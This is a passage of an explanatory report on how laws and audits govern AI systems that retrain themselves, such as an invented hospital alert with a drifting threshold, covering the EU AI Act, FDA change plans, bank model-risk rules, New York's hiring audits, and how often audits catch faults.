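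Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions on workers at least every two years and involve the workers' representatives. The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and request a review, and the platform must reply to the review request within two weeks.

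These rules don't apply to a hospital that employs its own nurses. But if the hospital used how quickly nurses respond to the alert to assess their performance, it would probably be using a high-risk employment system under the AI Act. It would have to tell the nurses and their representatives before using the system for that purpose.

### Logging rules and an unfinished standard

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists specific fields to log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It doesn't explicitly require a medical alert system to log its threshold or model version, although it would be hard to identify a substantial modification without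 them. It is also unclear whether the system must log each score that produced no alert, which was the record the committee needed most in the ward's case.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Six months is short for a medical dispute. If a family first complains seven months after a patient's collapse, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted the decision record. The cost of storage is no reason to delete the ward's records that soon, but privacy law may require the hospital to justify keeping them longer.

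The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An auditor could still have a description of the updating procedure but no record of the threshold in force on a particular night. The Act doesn't generally require a supplier to give the hospital its logs. The supplier's instructions must explain, where relevant, how the hospital can collect and store logs, and national authorities can demand access to them. Otherwise, the hospital needs a contract to get copies from the supplier.

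Technical standards should supply some of the missing detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. The *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, Germany's standards body, now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which indicates that the final international version has been published, but still shows the European version as a draft. A separate European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. It entered public comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

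Organisations can already use the international standard to design their logs, but following it doesn't give them the legal advantage of a harmonised standard. If a system follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had come out by then. It concerns quality management, not logging.

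### Duties while the system is in use

Before a learning system goes on sale, the AI Act requires its provider to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. In a hospital, a correct alert can look like a false alarm in the data for the next update, because treatment prevented the predicted outcome. The provider would have to show how the system avoids learning from that mistake, for example by excluding treated patients' outcomes from automatic updates and having people check them. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, and every method of correcting for treatment has weaknesses.

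The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make sure that the system performs consistently throughout its life. If the ward's instructions stated a sensitivity of 70 per cent, the alert might no longer comply under Thursday's settings, which reached 61 per cent in testing. One week's cases are too few to settle this.

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse performance data under a written monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. The deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the provider immediately. Each needs the other's information to do this well, because the provider may see the same fault in several hospitals, while each hospital knows what happened to its own patients.

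The Act's rules on human oversight rely on people doing much of what the experiments show they find difficult. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak safeguard because the bias can persist despite training and warnings. The deployer has a more practical duty to appoint overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need. An analyst who can see and reverse the nightly thresholds would meet this requirement better than a nurse who sees only the pages.

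The provider must also have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff for matters such as modifications, testing and monitoring. The Act places no equally broad duty on the deployer. A hospital could therefore appoint trained overseers without naming the manager who answers for the limit of 20 alerts. The UK's bank principles go further by calling for a senior manager to take responsibility for the whole framework for managing models. That manager stays accountable after delegating the work.

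Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Each member state decides how far public bodies, such as public hospitals, can be fined.

### Duties side by side

| Rules | Who keeps logs or other records | Who approves changes | Who oversees the system | How long records last |
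|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | provider, with a notified body for most medical software; no new assessment for planned changes | trained people appointed by the deployer | logs at least six months; provider's technical documentation ten years |
| FDA change control plan | manufacturer, in its quality records | the FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer approves each change under it | manufacturer monitors the device; the plan creates no general duty for hospitals | quality records for the device's expected life, and at least two years |
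| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | bank; an inventory of models is common practice | bank, under its own policy | experts with enough independence to challenge the model | no fixed period |
| Canada's E-23 | bank or insurer, in an inventory showing versions, reviewers and approvers | approver named by the institution, before the change | reviewers independent of the developers | retired models and their documents for a period the institution sets |
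| UK's SS1/23 | bank, in its model documentation | bank, which must also watch for accumulated changes | senior manager responsible for the framework; independent validators | no fixed period |
| EU Platform Work Directive | platform, with no set form of log | platform, after informing workers and consulting on substantial changes | trained staff who can override decisions | no fixed period for logs; evaluation at least every two years |

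The bank rules focus on models, so a bank could follow them and still be unable to reconstruct a decision about one customer. It might know which version was in use and who approved it, but not which inputs the model received. Other laws, such as those on credit and data protection, may require more. In the EU, banks keep the AI Act's logs as part of the records they already maintain under financial services law.

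### The ward alert under these rules

If the hospital is in the EU and the alert goes on sale after 2 August 2028, the alert would almost certainly be a high-risk system, because EU device law requires a notified body to assess software that monitors vital signs or informs treatment. The Commission also interprets this test broadly in its draft guidelines, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Some of the duties may still change for medical devices, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that the AI Act's requirements can be limited.

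Assume that the supplier's approved plan lets the threshold move between 0.27 and 0.33. Different changes would then have different consequences:

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday night: 0.30 to 0.32 | planned, so no new assessment | within the plan, so no new submission if it passes the tests |
| Tuesday night: 0.32 to 0.35 | unplanned; new assessment if it affects compliance, for example with the declared accuracy | outside the plan; new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
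| Supplier offers the score for deciding who can go home | new purpose, so a new assessment | new intended use, so almost certainly a new submission |

Tuesday's update would probably need approval in both places because it makes the alert miss more patients. No regulator could respond overnight, so the program would have to stop at 0.33.

The invented hospital had set no range. If the supplier's documentation said only that the program would keep alerts below 20 a day, the supplier could claim that it had planned a threshold of 0.36, or even 0.60. A careful notified body would reject that description because it puts no limit on the loss of sensitivity. Much of the protection depends on how well somebody reads the plan before the alert goes on sale. The notified bodies that assess medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before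 the rules start, so they may lack capacity.

The instructions must describe the planned changes, so the hospital's operations manager would also have known that the threshold could move and by how much. The hospital would still have chosen its limit on alerts, but picking a value from the supplier's permitted range is ordinary use of the product and shouldn't make the hospital a provider.

After the patient's collapse, the alert should not update itself again until someone has saved the version in use. EU device law forbids a manufacturer to alter a device during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it has first told the authorities. The AI Act has a similar rule for serious incidents, but its reporting duty for medical devices covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already deals with injuries. A program that recalibrates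 at midnight could destroy the evidence before anyone has read the incident report, so the switch that lets the nurse in charge pause updates also helps to preserve it.

### Principles or fixed rules?

The US agencies defend principles because a similar model can pose different risks at two banks. The same is true of hospitals, as the widely differing thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model showed. A law that let every hospital move its threshold by five points would allow a large change at some hospitals and a small one at others.

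Detailed rules can also demand work that is impractical for some systems. UK banks objected to a draft principle on dynamic recalibration, saying that automatically recalculating performance tests would take too much computing for some trading and pricing models. The regulator merged that principle into its general principle on model changes. It also removed three detailed clauses on how banks should escalate problems. The revised principles keep the aim of catching accumulated changes but let each bank find a workable method.

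Someone has to write the details of fixed rules, and this can take longer than lawmakers expect. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI, and the delay was one reason for postponing the AI Act's duties. Principles can take effect sooner because they leave the details to each organisation.

But leaving organisations to define a material change lets them choose a definition that suits them. A lender that profits from a new model may decide that only a very large change needs approval. If each lender uses a different measure, a supervisor can't easily compare them. Principles are also hard for small organisations to apply, because they may not have anyone able to choose a sensible criterion. Many of the comments on Canada's guideline were requests for more detail on topics such as self-learning models, how often to review models and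 what to do about uncooperative suppliers. OSFI often answered that institutions should decide for themselves.

The strongest reason for binding rules is that some customers can't get the documentation they need from suppliers. OSFI tells institutions to make sure they get adequate documentation, even from suppliers who don't want to provide it. A large bank may be able to do that, but a small hospital probably can't. The AI Act instead places duties directly on suppliers, including describing planned changes to the system in its instructions, so customers don't have to bargain for that information.

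The case for fixed rules is stronger for records than for performance limits. Every organisation needs much the same basic records, and for most systems they cost little to keep. The acceptable number of missed patients or refused loans depends much more on local circumstances. Without prescribing a number, a law could still require every organisation to limit total change since the last fully tested version and to name the person who approved that limit. The hospital might still have chosen a maximum threshold as high as 0.50, but a manager would have had to sign off on it in March.

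## Do organisations check these systems, and what do the checks find?

Most evidence on checking comes from surveys in which organisations describe their own practice. Testing appears to be common but far from universal. Much less is known about adaptive systems, because published figures rarely separate them from locked ones.

### What hospitals report

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises Nong and colleagues' analysis of 2,425 US hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's annual software survey in 2023. About 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models, most often to predict how inpatients' health would develop. Of these hospitals, 61 per cent had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do both.

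Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 and 2024 surveys in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Between the two years, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose from 62.6 to 70.7 per cent for accuracy and from 45 to 56.9 per cent for bias. In 2024, 58.1 per cent evaluated or monitored models after launch, the most important check for a system that changes.

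*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey question covers evaluation with data from the hospital or its health system. A hospital in a large chain could therefore answer yes after a test that used data from patients elsewhere in the chain. The figures also don't show how thorough the tests were, or whether anyone changed a model because of them.

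The share of hospitals that could not say who had developed the models they use rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024, though such a sudden rise may partly reflect how the survey recorded the answers. In 2024, 74 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI named more than one body as accountable for evaluating it, which again raises the risk that each will leave the job to another.

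None of these figures separates locked models from adaptive ones. Most hospitals get at least some of their models from their medical-record software supplier, and those are probably locked between releases. One careful local test is a reasonable start for such a model, but for the ward alert it would cover only the settings in use that night.

The 2025 survey covers adoption rather than testing. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. About half of the hospitals with any AI said they had self-developed tools. The researchers think most of these were commercial models that staff had modified, for instance by writing prompts. A hospital that modifies a model in this way can't leave all the testing to its supplier.

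### What banks and their regulator report

The latest British figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Among the 105 that completed the full survey, 94 per cent had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

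Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier, and 34 per cent of respondents said limited insight into such systems was a major constraint on using them. The survey classifies AI agents by how freely they act, and only 2 per cent of firms had agents with broad autonomy. Autonomy is separate from adaptation, because an agent that acts alone may never learn, and a system that only advises, such as the ward alert, can still learn every night.

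The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has looked at self-changing models more directly. In October 2025 it held two sessions with chief risk officers from 21 firms (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The PRA's slides for these sessions reported that firms generally monitored riskier models more often, but that their policies mostly set no numerical limits for performance (Bank of England, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, 2025). Without such a limit, a firm can monitor a model for months as it gets worse and never reach a point where it has to act.

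The PRA thought that checks every six months might be too rare for a model that recalibrates itself, because its changes can quickly add up to more risk than the firm had accepted. On the ward, six months would cover about 180 updates. The PRA suggested that firms set measurable triggers for revalidating a model, approve fallback models in advance and, in extreme cases, use a kill switch.

Some firms did not follow their own policies. A firm's policy might class every AI model as at least medium complexity while its inventory listed them as low. Since the inventory helps determine how closely a firm checks a model, such an error can weaken every later check. The slides contain only the regulator's side of the discussion and don't include the number of firms that had each problem or the number that used models that recalibrate themselves. The PRA planned to repeat the sessions in 2026, according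 to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

### A slow decline is not an adverse event

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Such devices are generally locked once authorised, as Afdideh and colleagues note, so the study covers an easier case than adaptive systems.

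Most reports concerned a few products. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and a blood glucose monitor for 275. The paper attributes more than 98 per cent of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its own table shows that any four account for at most 82 per cent. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because nobody knows how often each device is used and a conscientious manufacturer may report more. One patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both an emergency alert had failed to reach the right people. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2 per cent of the AI devices cleared by July 2023. The other devices may be safe, or nobody may have recognised or reported their failures.

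A more serious weakness is that the reports describe single events. If a device gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that is not a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same 80 per cent to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but nobody can detect this from a single patient's result. Babic and colleagues point out that neither input drift nor concept drift is a reportable event.

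The ward alert would fall into this gap. Thursday's collapse might be reported as an injury, but the drop in sensitivity from about 70 to 61 per cent over three nights would not be reported, because the program worked as designed. An investigator might also be unable to match an injury report to a version of the alert, because the alert's settings change nightly and 32 per cent of the reports that Babic and colleagues examined did not give the date of the event.

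They propose that manufacturers report every quarter on a device's performance and on significant changes to its training data or conditions of use. This would suit a device that changes once or twice a year. An adaptive alert changes about 90 times a quarter, so its manufacturer would also have to report the total change and the worst version from that quarter.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

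Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output replaces human discretion or outweighs the other factors in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer who publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which is true.

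Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law did not cover it, and published nothing.

The city's enforcement did little to show whether companies were complying. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city department responsible received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters did not reach the department.

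Neither study established which of the tools were adaptive. The law treats adaptive and fixed tools alike, so a tool that retrains every week needs an audit no more often than one that never changes. Auditors normally use past hiring data, which for an adaptive tool can come from many versions. Suppose a tool selects 40 per cent of men all year, but 38 per cent of women for the first nine months and, after an update, 26 per cent for the last three. If applications arrive evenly, the yearly rate for women is 35 per cent and the impact ratio is 35/40 = 0.88, which looks acceptable, but the version in use on the day of the audit has a ratio of 26/40 = 0.65.

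### One version in 365

An auditor who tests only the current version avoids this averaging, but with nightly updates and a yearly audit, they test only one version in 365. A fault that arises at a random time and persists will run for six months on average before the next audit, or about six weeks if audits are quarterly.

Those averages assume that the audit always finds the fault. If each audit has an independent chance p of finding it, and T is the time between audits, the average delay is

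T × (1/p − 1/2)

If each audit has a 50% chance of catching a fault, the fault goes undetected for 18 months on average under yearly audits and four and a half months under quarterly ones. The real delay may be longer, because an auditor who repeats the same test may well miss the same fault every time. The organisation also needs time to receive the report and repair the system, and more frequent audits do not shorten that time.

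Temporary faults are harder to catch. If the ward's program goes wrong for one week and then recovers, a yearly test of the current version has about a 2 per cent chance of falling in that week, and quarterly tests raise the chance to about 8 per cent. An auditor with good update records is much more likely to catch the fault, without visiting more often. If she checks the records for 30 nights chosen at random from the past year, she has a 45 per cent chance of including a night from the faulty week. If she checks every seventh night, she is certain to include one, although staff who knew the pattern could make those nights look good. She would still discover the fault months late, but the hospital could then trace the patients it affected.

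### What an audit can guarantee after an update

In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang study whether an audit's result can still hold after a company changes its model. Their auditor can send test cases to the model and see only its decisions. The company may then switch to any model that gives the same answers to those cases, so the auditor wants a fairness estimate that is accurate for all such models.

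This is possible if the model belongs to a simple, known family. Suppose an auditor can submit test scores, in steps of 0.01, to the ward's threshold rule. By halving the range each time, she needs about seven tests to learn that 0.30 triggers an alert and 0.29 does not. Any threshold rule that produces those same two results must treat every patient as the audited rule did, so her findings remain valid for that rule too.

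Auditors can guarantee much less about flexible models. Godinot and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any data, no method of choosing test cases works better than choosing them at random. An update could leave such a model's answers to all 1,000 of an auditor's test cases unchanged and alter its decisions on everyone else. Large modern models come close to this flexibility. An auditor of such a system needs access to its version history or some control over its updates, because questions alone will not reveal what the system does after the audit.

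The theory also fits honest adaptation poorly. The ward's program moves the threshold to change some answers, so it would break the condition. Limiting how many decisions may change gives a weaker guarantee but still allows updates. Suppose a tool selects a share r of some group at the audit. If later versions change the decision for at most a share d of that group, the new selection rate must lie between r − d and r + d.

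A hiring tool might select 40 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women when it is audited, an impact ratio of 0.90. If updates have since changed at most 2 per cent of the decisions in each group, the worst possible ratio is 34/42 = 0.81. At 3 per cent it is 33/43 = 0.77, so the audit no longer shows that the ratio is above 0.8. The employer could therefore order a new audit once updates have changed 2 per cent of the decisions in either group, however long that takes.

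The employer can measure this by running the audited and current versions on the same applicants, without waiting to see how anyone performs in the job. As with the fixed reference, each comparison has to be with the audited version. These comparisons would not reveal a change in who applies, which can alter the ratio even if the tool stays the same.

### Would continuous auditing be better?

In continuous auditing, software runs checks every day or after every update, and an auditor investigates the exceptions. People could not do all of this by hand. If a full audit took an outside team 20 working days, auditing every nightly update would take 7,300 working days a year, the work of more than 30 full-time auditors.

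Automated checks take little effort to run, but they create work. Suppose the software makes 20 checks a night and each has a one in a hundred chance of giving a false alarm. Someone would have to investigate about 73 false alarms a year, and might dismiss a real alarm as another false one. Checking more often also does not produce more evidence. The ward has only six or seven known deteriorations a day, so a sensitivity figure calculated each night would mostly reflect chance.

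Different checks therefore need different intervals. For the ward, a workable schedule might be:

| Check | How often | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is within its approved range; records are complete; replay gives the recorded output | every night | software, with the duty analyst investigating exceptions |
| Share of decisions changed since the last audit | every week | duty analyst |
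| Sensitivity against the fixed reference, overall and by patient group | every quarter | clinical risk team |
| Whether the limit of 20 alerts is still justified, and whether the other checks work | every year, and after a serious incident | outside auditor |

The nightly and weekly checks need someone inside the hospital, which makes them somewhat less independent. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely publish the results. External auditors are more independent, but if they arrive only after launch, harm can continue until they finish and the organisation fixes the problems. An outside auditor whose software ran on the ward every night might also lose some independence, because she would be reluctant to report that her own checks had failed.

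The accounting scholar Michael Power would doubt that more auditing would solve the problem. Verma and colleagues quote his 1996 description of audit as "an active process of making things auditable". In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argues that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system of controls, which is easier than checking whether its work is any good. The organisation responds by producing whatever auditors can check. The paperwork may then no longer reflect the work, or staff may start working in whatever way produces the best paperwork. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more audits.

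Power drew mainly on financial auditing and British public services, not AI, and he interpreted how institutions behave rather than measuring it. But the British survey is consistent with his argument. Nearly every firm had a policy, which is easy to show an auditor, while only about half monitored their systems. A ward with perfect update records could have the same weakness if the analyst ticked "reviewed" every morning without looking at the threshold.

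His critique applies less to audits that test what a system does. University researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, which was locked, by comparing its predictions with outcomes for their own hospital's patients, not by inspecting Epic's documents. Replay and tests on past cases also check what a system does. They can still become a routine if the hospital always uses the same cases, because a supplier may learn to do well on those.

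A hospital can also test its audits by planting faulty updates in a copy of the system, such as one that stops alerts for patients over 80, and counting how many the auditors find. Staff would have to keep the copy away from patients and avoid telling the auditors what to look for. If the auditors found three of ten planted faults, a similar real fault would last, by the formula above, an average of 34 months with yearly audits and eight and a half months with quarterly ones.
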